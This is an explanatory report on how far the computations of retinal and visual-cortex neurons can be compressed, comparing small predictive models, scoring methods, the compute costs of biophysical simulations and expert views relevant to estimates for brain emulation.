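# How compressible is biological neural computation? What predictive models of the retina and visual cortex show

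## What it means to compress a neural computation

The retina and the visual cortex turn patterns of light into patterns of electrical activity in nerve cells, and neuroscientists model that process in two ways. Some simulate the physics of the cells' membranes on a computer. Others fit a mathematical function, now usually an artificial neural network, that predicts a given cell's response directly from an image. If a small function predicts the response well, it amounts to a compressed version of the neural computation. How far the computation can be compressed affects how much computing power it would take to do what a brain does, a quantity that some forecasts of artificial intelligence and brain emulation rely on.

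The fitted functions can be very small. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate network to each of 166 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys. Each network passes the image through 16 filters, then combines their outputs into about seven further feature maps. On average, these "minimodels" predicted 56 percent of the variation that any model could predict from the image. The best earlier model of the same recordings predicted 50 percent, using the first five layers of VGG-19, a large network for labelling photographs. A minimodel's 16 filters, each 25 by 25 pixels, contain 10,000 adjustable numbers, and the rest of the network adds on the order of a thousand. The five VGG-19 layers contain about 555,000. Recent work on V4, a later visual area, supports the same conclusion.

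A physical simulation of cortical cells is much larger. Dai, Gratiy and colleagues (2020), in *Brain Modeling ToolKit*, built a demonstration network of 12,500 model neurons based on mouse visual cortex. They divided each of the 10,000 excitatory cells into 264 pieces and each of the 2,500 inhibitory cells into 121, with a separate voltage for every piece. The computer therefore has to update about 2.9 million voltages at every small step of simulated time. Whether most of this biophysical detail is unnecessary depends on what each kind of model does, how experimenters score it, and which computational resources one counts.

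### From the eye to the cortex

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect incoming signals, and a long fibre called the axon carries outgoing ones. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep ion concentrations different inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes how neurons use this voltage to signal. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon. At a synapse, where the axon meets another cell, the spike lets calcium in, which can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a thin gap and open channels in the receiving cell. This slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, and modellers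 often summarise the size of that change as a single number, the synaptic weight.

Vision starts with photoreceptors, the retinal cells that respond to light. They pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. Horizontal and amacrine cells carry signals sideways between these pathways. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each at the end of its own circuit from the photoreceptors. The retina already compresses the signal heavily, with 100 million photoreceptors feeding one million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve (Virgili and Marre, 2025, *Retinal processing of natural scenes*).

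The signal then passes through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex, and then to further areas, including V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, or IT. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* (2026), neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular orientations, many in V4 to the curvature of an object's boundary, and those in IT to more complex shapes. Each neuron also has a receptive field, the region of the visual scene that affects its firing, and these fields are larger in later areas. *Multi-Scale Spatial Concatenations of Local Features in Natural Scenes and Scene Classification* (2013) gives typical widths of 0.1 to 1 degree of visual angle in V1, about 5 degrees in V4 and roughly 6 to 12 degrees in IT. A thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees.

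To find out what one of these neurons does, an experimenter shows the animal thousands of images and records the neuron's activity after each. Du and colleagues used monkey recordings from a probe with 32 recording sites, which picked up spikes electrically while 7,250 images appeared for 60 milliseconds each. For mice, they used a microscope and a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. This let them record 29,608 neurons, though the glow is an indirect and slower measure of activity than spikes. Both methods produce a table with one number for each neuron's response to each image. The table leaves out the exact timing of spikes within each response and all the voltage changes that never reached threshold, and most of the computation in a biophysical simulation goes to calculating these details.

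### Models from ion channels to image filters

The most detailed models in regular use for whole neurons are multi-compartment models, which divide the cell into pieces (compartments) and treat each as having one voltage. Their equations, which descend from Hodgkin and Huxley's work on the squid giant axon, describe how gates for sodium, potassium and other ions open and close depending on the voltage, and how current flows between neighbouring compartments. Such models can have thousands of compartments, although two to five may be enough in many situations (Zanichelli, Schons et al., *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

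Shrinking the cell to a single compartment gives a point neuron. A point neuron can keep the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, with four or more changing quantities, or make do with fewer. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has just one, a voltage V that obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where I is the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time the voltage takes to leak away. When V crosses a threshold the model registers a spike and resets. The arithmetic per neuron runs from a few operations per simulated millisecond to thousands, depending on the choice.

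All of these models take synaptic input or injected current. None of them can predict a V1 neuron's response to a photograph unless somebody also models the cells that feed it, back to the retina, and the wiring between them. Models that start from the image avoid the whole problem. The simplest is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model:

r = N(k · x)

Here x is the list of pixel brightnesses, k is a filter with one weight per pixel, and N is a fixed curve, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The predicted response r is high when the image resembles the filter. LN models do reasonably well for some retinal cells and for simple stimuli such as uniform flicker. They fail on natural scenes, even in the retina, as Virgili and Marre point out.

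A subunit model adds up many small LN units:

r = Σ wᵢ N(kᵢ · x)

In Meister's account of the retina, each unit corresponds to a bipolar cell, and the ganglion cell sums the units' outputs with weights wᵢ. The curve N lets the model approximate any function of the image, given enough well-chosen units. Without N, the sum would collapse into one big filter, and the extra units would add nothing. The model treats cells as points, which is sometimes wrong. In the starburst amacrine cell, for example, different dendrites seem to compute different things. Meister's remedy is to give each dendrite its own LN unit, which adds some detail without modeling ion channels.

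Deep networks add further layers of filters and curves. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for vision, each layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. Often all the recorded neurons share a core of these layers, and each neuron has its own small readout, a set of weights that selects the features and positions relevant to it. In Du and colleagues' minimodels, the neurons share only the first layer, and the rest is fit to each neuron separately.

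So a deep network for one V1 neuron replaces the retina, the thalamus and the cortical circuitry leading up to that neuron, as well as the neuron itself. But it replaces only the part of these cells' behaviour that ends up in the table.

### Scoring a prediction

A natural first score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, often squared to give a share of variance. But a neuron's spike count varies between repeated presentations of the same image, and a model whose only input is the image cannot predict that variation. A modest score could therefore result from a poor model or a noisy neuron.

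Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated a neuron's noisy responses to 362 images, each shown four times. Even a model that perfectly matched the neuron's true average responses had a squared correlation of only 0.67.

The usual cure is to repeat some of the images and measure how much of the variance comes back. That repeatable part is the explainable variance. The noise-corrected R², which Du and colleagues call the fraction of explainable variance explained, is the share of it that the model predicts:

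noise-corrected R² = 1 − (prediction error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

Suppose a neuron's responses have a total variance of 1, of which 50 percent repeats across trials and 50 percent is noise. A model predicts 40 percent of the total, leaving an error of 0.6. Unpredictable noise accounts for 0.5 of that error, and the model's failure to predict some of the repeatable part accounts for the other 0.1. The corrected score is 1 − (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

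Papers that report correlations correct them differently, by dividing by the square root of the correlation between repeated trials. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (2025) explains that the square root is needed because both trials are noisy when two trials are compared, but only the trial is noisy when it is compared with a model. In the same example, the raw correlation is √0.4, about 0.63, and the trial-to-trial correlation is 0.5. Dividing 0.63 by √0.5 gives about 0.89, which squares to 0.8 again. The two methods can give different results when a model gets the pattern of responses right but their size wrong, since correlation ignores scale.

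Corrected scores can still be unreliable. Pospisil and Bair tested several published corrections on noisy simulated data, and one gave an average of 1.04 when the true value was 0.5. They also found that up to about 40 percent of the neurons in some modern recordings were too noisy to be of much use in testing any model. Experimenters usually drop such cells. Du and colleagues kept only the 14,504 of their 29,608 mouse neurons that had an explainable share above 15 percent, so their mouse scores describe the more reliable half.

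"Noise" here includes all variation in a neuron's response between two showings of the same image, even variation caused by what the animal is doing or attending to. Mouse V1 neurons carry a good deal of information about behaviour, though monkey V1 neurons seem to carry much less. A model can score 1.0 on this measure without predicting any of this variation.

### Three kinds of cost

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. A parameter is a number in a model that is set by fitting, such as a filter weight. Memory is the space a computer needs to store the parameters and every quantity it has to keep track of while running the model, such as the 2.9 million voltages.

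A model can be small by one of these three measures and large by another. One of the minimodels' 25-by-25 filters has only 625 parameters, but applying it across an 80-by-80-pixel image takes about 8 million FLOP, because the computer does 625 multiplications and about as many additions at each of about 6,400 positions. A program can also use less memory by doing more computation. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Lacking the memory, Izhikevich had the program regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the speed of moving data between processors now limit simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain more than arithmetic does.

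### Compressibility as a ratio

Compressibility is the computational resources a detailed reference simulation uses, divided by those used by the smallest model that is accurate enough. This ratio is defined only for a specific reference simulation, required accuracy, range of inputs, and measure of resources.

Dai and colleagues provide a rare case in which all four are known. Their model of mouse V1 has 230,000 neurons and comes in two versions with the same cells and connections. One version uses multi-compartment neurons for the central 50,000 cells and point neurons around them, while the other uses point neurons throughout. With drifting stripes as input, both produced firing rates and direction preferences broadly like those in real mice. Simulating one second of activity took slightly over an hour on 384 processor cores for the detailed version and about three minutes on one core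 for the point-neuron version. That is a compressibility of nearly 8,000 in processor time, though some of the gap may come from running the versions on different software.

The figure depends on each of the four choices. It would drop to exactly one if we counted connections instead of processor time, since the two versions have the same wiring. A reference with compartments in all 230,000 cells would raise it. If the model must also reproduce the electric field that an electrode picks up outside the cells, the point-neuron version no longer qualifies, because calculating that field requires neurons with spatial extent. A model that is accurate enough on striped patterns may not be accurate enough on natural scenes, as the LN model's results in the retina suggest.

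Many disputes about the brain's computing needs arise because people leave one of these choices unstated. The best-known estimates for emulating a human brain, from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s, mostly because they assume different amounts of biological detail are needed for a faithful copy. Carlsmith noticed that experts also differ in where they start. Some start with a simple model that has worked and want evidence before adding detail, while others start with the full biophysics and want evidence before removing any.

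Comparing the minimodels' 11,000 parameters with the 2.9 million voltages in the 12,500-neuron network doesn't measure compression, even though the second number is more than 250 times the first. The parameters are fitted weights, while the voltages are the changing state of a running simulation. The minimodels also had to predict monkey neurons' responses to photographs, whereas the network simulates a patch of mouse cortex that received only random spikes from 1,000 artificial sources. Dai and colleagues tuned it to produce a rhythm of about 20 cycles per second.

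## What a detailed simulation of neurons costs

The FLOP/s a detailed simulation needs is the number of floating-point operations per compartment per time step, multiplied by the number of compartments and the number of time steps per second. Modellers choose all three, so totals for a human brain differ by many orders of magnitude.

### One compartment, one time step

Modellers treat a compartment as a small electrical circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, and each type of ion channel as a variable resistor paired with a battery. The battery stands for the difference in ion concentration across the membrane, which drives ions through any open channel. With Hodgkin and Huxley's sodium and potassium channels and a constant leak, the voltage V obeys

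C dV/dt = −g_Na·m³h·(V − E_Na) − g_K·n⁴·(V − E_K) − g_L·(V − E_L) + I_syn + Σ gⱼ·(Vⱼ − V)

C is the capacitance. The first three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each is a maximum conductance g, times the fraction of channels open, times the difference between V and E, the voltage at which that current stops. I_syn is the current from synapses, and the final sum adds up the current from each neighbouring compartment j.

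The open fractions depend on gates inside the channels. A sodium channel conducts when three m gates and one h gate are all open, hence m³h, and a potassium channel needs four n gates. Each gate variable changes according to

dm/dt = α(V)·(1 − m) − β(V)·m

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β the rate at which open ones close. At every time step the simulator goes through the same sequence:

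1. From the latest voltage, it calculates α and β for each of the three kinds of gate.
2. It uses those rates to update m, h and n.
3. It multiplies the open fractions by the conductances and voltage gaps to get the ion currents.
4. It adds the synaptic current and the flow to or from neighbouring compartments.
5. It divides the total by C, multiplies by the length of the step, and adds the result to V.

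A square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad. If the currents into it add up to 10 microamps, its voltage rises by 10 millivolts per millisecond, or 1 millivolt in a step of 0.1 milliseconds.

These equations produce a spike without an explicit rule for one. A rise in voltage opens sodium gates, the sodium current raises the voltage further, and within about a millisecond the slower h and n gates bring it back down. The integrate-and-fire model replaces this process with a threshold and a reset, which avoids most of the arithmetic.

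Steps 4 and 5 are a little harder in practice. Current moves between close neighbouring compartments so fast that updating them one at a time becomes unstable unless the time steps are tiny. Simulators therefore usually solve for all the voltages in a cell together, as a set of linear equations. Dendrites branch but do not rejoin, so the amount of computation still grows only in proportion to the number of compartments.

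### From one neuron to 100 billion

The usual figures for single neurons come from Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 operation counts, which Carlsmith reused. Integrate-and-fire models and their close relatives need 5 to 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. A single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment needs 120 FLOP per 0.1 milliseconds, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. Izhikevich assumed ten operations per exponential, so the six exponentials in the gate rates account for half of the 120. The Hodgkin–Huxley compartment needs 240 times as many FLOP/s as the simplest integrate-and-fire neuron because it takes 24 times as many operations per step and ten times as many steps.

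Izhikevich's own model has two equations, which he derived from models of the Hodgkin–Huxley type by preserving the geometry of their behaviour, and it takes 13 FLOP per millisecond. In Sandberg and Bostrom's summary of his comparison, it reproduces 21 biological features of neurons, such as firing that slows under a steady input, while the basic integrate-and-fire model reproduces three. Hodgkin–Huxley scores 19, but only because Izhikevich could not find suitable parameters for the rest in a reasonable time. So if only the firing pattern matters, his model seems to reduce the computation a hundredfold relative to Hodgkin–Huxley, without a deep network. However, the comparison covers only current injected into the cell body, and leaves out what the dendrites do with their inputs.

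Including the dendrites means adding compartments. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, a common guideline is to make each compartment a tenth to a twentieth of the dendrite's length constant, the distance over which a steady voltage decays to about 37 percent of its starting value. At a twentieth, the voltage falls by about 5 percent from one compartment to the next. Length constants are typically 2 to 5 millimetres, which would allow compartments of 100 micrometres or more, but heavily branched cells may need compartments of 10 micrometres or less because their branches are so close together. NEURON, a widely used simulator, can set the number of compartments automatically from the cell's anatomy and electrical properties. Sandberg and Bostrom assume roughly one compartment per synapse, about 10,000 per neuron, whereas Dai and colleagues' excitatory cells had 264.

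The totals below assume that each compartment takes as much computation as a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron and that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model neuron | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire and relatives | 1 ms | 5,000–13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1 compartment | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 264 compartments | 0.1 ms | 320 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |
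| Hodgkin–Huxley, 264 compartments | 0.025 ms | 1.3 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 0.1 ms | 12 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The figures in the lower rows are rough. Many detailed models place their main ion channels only around the cell body, and a stretch of dendrite without them needs far fewer than 120 operations. But real neurons have many more than two types of channel. It is also unclear what time step to use. Carlsmith mentions work in which even integrate-and-fire networks needed steps of 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large networks of such neurons that recognise digits, typically uses steps of 1 millisecond, which would take a thousandth as much computation.

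Synapses add a further cost. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for the operations needed per second of biological time:

cost = c_U·N/dt + c_P·F·N·p

The first term is the computation needed to update each of N neurons once every time step dt, with c_U operations per update. The second is the computation needed to deliver spikes, which is c_P operations per delivery times the number of deliveries. That number depends on the firing rate F and the number of synapses per neuron p. At one spike per second and 10,000 synapses, each neuron makes 10,000 deliveries a second. If a delivery takes one FLOP, this adds less than 1 percent to the 1.2 million FLOPs per second needed to update a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, but it is twice the 5,000 needed to update the integrate-and-fire neuron that needs the least computation.

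The formula assumes that a synapse requires no computation between spikes. If the simulator updates every synapse at every step of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron requires 100 million synaptic updates a second, and the whole brain requires 10¹⁹ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. This choice can affect the estimate more than the choice between a point neuron and a Hodgkin–Huxley compartment.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

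Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a 2007 workshop in Oxford on whole brain emulation, the idea of scanning a particular brain and reproducing its function in software. They adapted a scale of 11 levels of detail from John Fiala, one of the participants, and for most levels they estimated the processing power needed to emulate a human brain.

| Level | What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
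|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | Individual spiking neurons and synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5 | Compartments, with their voltages, ion channels and currents | 10²² |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ |
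| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ |

There is no figure for levels 1 and 2, which represent whole brain regions or abstract modules, or for level 11, which represents quantum mechanics. Most multi-compartment models belong at level 5.

People often quote the estimates for levels 4 and 5, so their arithmetic is worth checking. For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 10 FLOP for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, a thousand times a second. That comes to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, ten times the figure they print. Counting only the neurons would give 10¹⁵, so nearly all of the level 4 estimate comes from updating synapses, which the computer does whether or not a spike has arrived.

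For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply 10¹⁵ compartments by 10³ FLOP and 10⁴ steps per second, which gives 10²² FLOP per second. But they describe the 10³ FLOP as the computation needed for a millisecond, not a step. On that reading, the multiplier is 10³ milliseconds per second and the total is 10²¹, which agrees with the 10,000-compartment row in the earlier table. They call their estimates "quite debatable", so a factor of ten makes little difference.

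Carlsmith gives a much higher figure, 10²⁴ FLOP/s, for one detailed model of a cortical cell scaled to the whole brain, and he marks it with a question mark. He multiplied the computation needed for an artificial network that imitates the model by about a thousand, because the network's creators had reported that it ran some 2,000 times faster than the model. Running time is a poor guide to the number of operations, since one program may use its processor far more efficiently than another.

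### The largest simulations so far

Actual simulations are a check on these estimates. The table shows how many seconds of computing each simulation needed per second of simulated activity. The figures for the first four simulations come from Sandberg and Bostrom, those for V1 from Dai and colleagues, and those for the 2025 mouse cortex from GeekWire, a technology news site.

| Simulation | Neurons | Detail | Computer | Seconds per simulated second |
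|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum, 2000 | 16 large cells, 244,000 small ones | 4,500 compartments per large cell | 128 processors | 4,500 |
| Human-sized network, 2005 | 100 billion | Point neurons | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Cortical columns, 2006 | 22 million | 6 compartments | Blue Gene supercomputer | 5,942 |
| Mouse-scale network, 2007 | 8 million | Point neurons | 4,096 processors | 10 |
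| Mouse V1, detailed, 2020 | 230,000 | Compartments in the central 50,000 | 384 cores | just over 3,600 |
| Mouse V1, simplified, 2020 | 230,000 | Point neurons | 1 core | about 180 |
| Whole mouse cortex, 2025 | about 9 million | Hundreds of compartments | 7.6 million cores | up to 32 |

The last of these is by Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues in Japan and at the Allen Institute, the Seattle research centre where Dai and colleagues built the V1 models. They used all of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that can reach 442 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Their model has 26 billion synapses and well over a billion compartments. The 2006 simulation had more neurons but only 132 million compartments.

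The speed of the Fugaku run seems to come almost entirely from the size of the machine. Multiplying cores by seconds and dividing by neurons gives about 27 core-seconds per neuron for each simulated second, compared with about 28 for the 50,000 detailed cells in the 2020 V1 model. Cores differ, so the near match is partly luck, but there is no sign that detailed neurons needed much less computation in the later of the two runs. The 2007 network of point neurons in *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) needed about 0.005 processor-seconds per neuron, some 5,000 times less, even though it ran on older chips. It was meant to have roughly as many neurons as one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex. It also had more synapses per neuron than the Fugaku model and a rule for changing their strength, which the Fugaku model lacks.

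Fugaku's top speed also limits how many operations the simulation could have used. In 32 seconds it can do at most 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1.6 × 10¹² per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons the maximum would be 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP/s, so Carlsmith's 10²⁴ is too high for cells at this level of detail, although his estimate was for a cell with active channels throughout its dendrites. The true count is probably far below the maximum, because processors in this kind of work spend much of their time waiting for data. Each neuron has nearly 3,000 synapses, which will account for part of the gap between the maximum and the 1.3 billion FLOP/s in the earlier table. In the 2006 simulation, synapses made up most of the load.

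That older run also shows how easy such figures are to misread. The machine took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of neural activity. Sandberg and Bostrom divide its speed by the number of neurons and get 0.5 million FLOP/s per neuron, but a real-time simulation at the same efficiency would have needed about 3 billion FLOP/s per neuron.

Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. If the running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, each simulated second would take about six hours.

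### The same circuit with and without the detail

To find out how much detail matters, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed simulating the same circuit at several resolutions and comparing the results. The Allen Institute's models of mouse visual cortex come closest to doing this.

The two V1 models receive identical input. 17,400 filters, representing 14 types of cell in the thalamus, turn a movie into spikes that drive the cortical cells. The detailed version specifies where each synapse sits on the dendrite, while the point-neuron version includes the connection but ignores its position. Both gave broadly realistic firing rates and direction preferences, but the detailed version needed nearly 8,000 times as much computation.

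This is good evidence that those two measures don't depend on simulating dendrites. It is weaker evidence about anything else, partly because modellers can tune a simplified network until it matches. Dai and colleagues report doing this with their smaller demonstration network of 12,500 neurons. After removing the compartments, they readjusted the synaptic strengths until the rhythm of about 20 cycles per second returned. They then replaced the network with three nodes, one each for the excitatory cells, the inhibitory cells and the outside input, and after more adjustment these produced the rhythm too. A rhythm in the population's average activity is evidently very easy to reproduce, and a three-node model can't predict when any one neuron fires.

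An earlier model of layer 4, the main input layer of V1, lost some accuracy when it was simplified. One of the project's three questions, listed in the Allen Institute's *Layer IV model of mouse primary visual cortex*, was how far the match with experiments depends on the level of detail. The model had 10,000 detailed cells surrounded by 35,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, and the team tested it on a range of visual stimuli. According to *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico*, an extremely simplified version still did satisfactorily on many measurements, but its numerical agreement with experiments got worse. That loss matters more to a reader who needs accurate numbers than to one who needs the right qualitative behaviour. The rules for which neurons connect to which were critical to the match between model and animal.

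None of these comparisons tests whether the circuit can do anything useful. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* comes closer to testing this, with a network of 51,978 point neurons that follows the anatomy of the Allen Institute's V1 model and performs several visual tasks. Point neurons wired like V1 can therefore be enough for those tasks, though a mouse might still use its dendrites to do them with fewer neurons or less training.

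### What the builders say the detail is for

The teams behind the detailed simulations mostly want to study mechanisms. Arkhipov and his colleagues hope that the mouse cortex model will eventually help explain diseases such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy. For that purpose, the model should include ion channels whether or not vision depends on them, because a drug or a mutation may act on a particular channel. Arkhipov also said that the Fugaku run showed that such a simulation is technically feasible, but that running it "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

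The model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once) and no detailed sensory input. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the simulator that ran it, says that the software accepts only a constant current as input by default, gives each cell an artificial axon and places synapses at random positions. Researchers therefore could not show this model a photograph and compare the responses of its V1 neurons with recordings, as Du and colleagues did with their minimodels. The simulation shows how much computation this biophysical detail requires, but not how accurately the model predicts neural responses.

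Some researchers think the brain's function depends on the detail. In the University of Electro-Communications' announcement (2025), Tadashi Yamazaki, the Fugaku paper's senior author, said that "God is in the details", but the simulation did not test this belief. Fiala was more specific at the 2007 workshop. He thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing what makes an individual brain distinctive, but that an emulation would probably need level 6 or finer to capture the computing done by ion channels, chemical signals inside the cell, adapting proteins and randomness at synapses. If Fiala is right, even the Fugaku model is too coarse, because it simulates the cell's electricity and almost none of its chemistry.

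## The main views on how much biological detail matters

Markus Meister, who studies the retina at Caltech, expects far less detail to matter than Fiala did. He thinks one number per cell, changing over time, is enough to explain most of what the retina does. Other researchers treat the success of simple models as evidence, but doubt that anyone can yet use it to estimate the brain's computing needs.

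Much of the record of these positions comes from interviews. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, many of them in 2019 and 2020, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which published summaries of the conversations. He warns that the experts were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured people who think the brain's work takes relatively little computation. The number of experts who held each view therefore proves little, and some may have changed their minds since.

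### Most of the detail is incidental

Researchers who expect simple models to be enough can argue as follows:

1. What happens inside a cell matters to the brain's work only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells.
2. In the retina, where experimenters can control the input and record the output, models made of point neurons already explain most of the known effects.
3. Much of a neuron's machinery exists because evolution had to build brains out of living cells, and a computer program has no use for it.
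4. Nothing yet discovered elsewhere in the brain forces a much more complicated explanation.
5. Therefore, most biophysical detail is incidental to the computation, and a far cheaper model could do the same work.

If only a neuron's outgoing signals matter, a modeller can ignore everything in the cell that doesn't affect them, but the path from incoming to outgoing signals could still be complicated. Several experts told Carlsmith that it can't be very complicated, because a neuron handles so little information. By his rough estimate, a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second and might send about 10. But a small input can require a lot of computation. Factoring RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits, took about 900 years of processor time. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister accepts that such tasks exist but sees no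 evidence that humans perform them.

The best evidence for the view comes from the retina. Meister argues that one model, with different settings, accounts for many effects that once seemed puzzling. Some ganglion cells respond when an object moves differently from its background, but not when an eye movement shifts the whole scene. Some respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one. Others fire near the front edge of a moving object, although slow photoreceptors should make them lag behind it. He also recalls that when a paper reported a new retinal effect, its three reviewers each independently explained how the existing model would produce it, including some of the numbers.

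Meister's hardest case is direction selectivity. Certain ganglion cells fire when an object crosses their receptive field in one direction and stay quiet when it crosses in the other. Much of this effect arises because starburst amacrine cells inhibit the ganglion cell from one side only. An object coming from that side triggers the inhibition early enough to cancel the excitation, while an object coming from the other side excites the cell first. A model made of point neurons with asymmetric wiring can reproduce this. The case is hard because the ganglion cells' dendrites can also produce spikes, and the order of synapses along a dendrite may contribute to the selectivity, both of which suggest using a multi-compartment model. Meister concludes that single neurons may have great computing capacity, but that this "may not always be the way nature uses them".

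A subunit model with enough units can approximate any function, so one objection is that its ability to fit each new effect is unsurprising. The reply is that the units correspond to real cells. Researchers first proposed them to explain why some ganglion cells in the cat fired whenever light moved within their receptive fields, even if the total amount of light stayed the same. Later work identified the units as bipolar cells. This gives the model a biological basis beyond its ability to fit data, though explaining the pattern of an effect is still easier than predicting a cell's response to an arbitrary natural scene.

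Meister allows that a single point neuron may not be enough for the cortex's pyramidal cells, its main excitatory neurons, because the tuft of dendrites farthest from the cell body behaves differently from the rest. He told Open Philanthropy that two point neurons, one for the tuft and one for the body, capture this fairly well with about twice the computation. Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist who builds network models of the retina, describes how chemistry can be simplified in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020). A photoreceptor responds to light through a complex chain of reactions, but a single linear filter can replace the chain at any one average light level. When the light level changes, the program has to adjust the filter's strength and timing, which Baccus also considers fairly easy.

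### What a computer chip suggests about counting parts

Carlsmith uses the V100, a processor often used for AI, to show how counting small parts can exaggerate a system's computing power. The chip has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. If someone who didn't understand the chip tried to simulate it and allowed one operation per transistor per tick, they would estimate that they needed 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

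Programmers have simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million clock cycles a second. The simulation ran at about a thousand on a computer running at about a billion, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's own cycles. A program that reproduced only the effects of the 6502's instructions could run far faster, because it could add two numbers directly instead of calculating the state of every transistor in the adding circuit.

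If neurons are like this, simulating their ion channels could take far more computation than reproducing what the neurons do requires. But engineers design chips so that all that matters about a transistor is whether its voltage is above or below a threshold. Rosa Cao, another of Carlsmith's experts, pointed out that digital computers get their speed and reliability by ignoring the rest of the physics. Brains did not evolve under that constraint. The comparison therefore shows that choosing too fine a level can inflate an estimate by five orders of magnitude, but not that ion channels are too fine a level for the brain. Carlsmith adds that someone who doesn't understand a system may also choose a level too coarse to reproduce what it does.

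### Why evolution might have built more than the task needs

Brains evolved under limits that don't apply to engineers. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on the energy an animal can eat, build itself from the inside and keep working as it grows. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, far too little to specify each of 10¹⁴ or more synapses, whereas an engineer can store a design of almost any size. Evolution also couldn't start again with better parts. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that chemical signalling is a primitive method, already visible in bacteria, that animals seem unable to replace.

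Unreliable parts may also account for some of the brain's size. Meister told Open Philanthropy that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because one noisy neuron can't do it reliably. A program could store the variable once, so a modeller could remove whole cells, not just the details inside them.

Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, a physicist and a neuroscientist, made a different argument, based on evolutionary history. They reasoned that the earliest neurons probably did something very simple, such as triggering movement in response to a stimulus. Evolution tends to adjust and recombine existing parts, and human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals. So the brain's abilities are more likely to come from how its neurons connect than from elaborate computing inside each one. Carlsmith found this argument interesting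 but did not investigate it. It is a plausible guess, but similar-looking cells can contain different channels and receptors, so the resemblance doesn't rule out complexity that evolved later.

### Detail does work that present tests miss

Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, starts from the opposite assumption. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019* (2019), he calls it a dangerous game to simplify mechanisms before understanding them. He thinks many common simplifications rest on habit more than on solid science. His arguments and those of three like-minded or sympathetic researchers combine into this case:

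1. A test shows that a model is adequate only for the inputs and outputs it covers.
2. Present tests cover a small part of what neurons do, and a high average score can hide an important failure.
3. In at least one well-studied circuit, biophysical detail does something that most simple models fail to reproduce.
4. Evolution adds mechanisms and gives them several functions, and biologists keep finding more of them.
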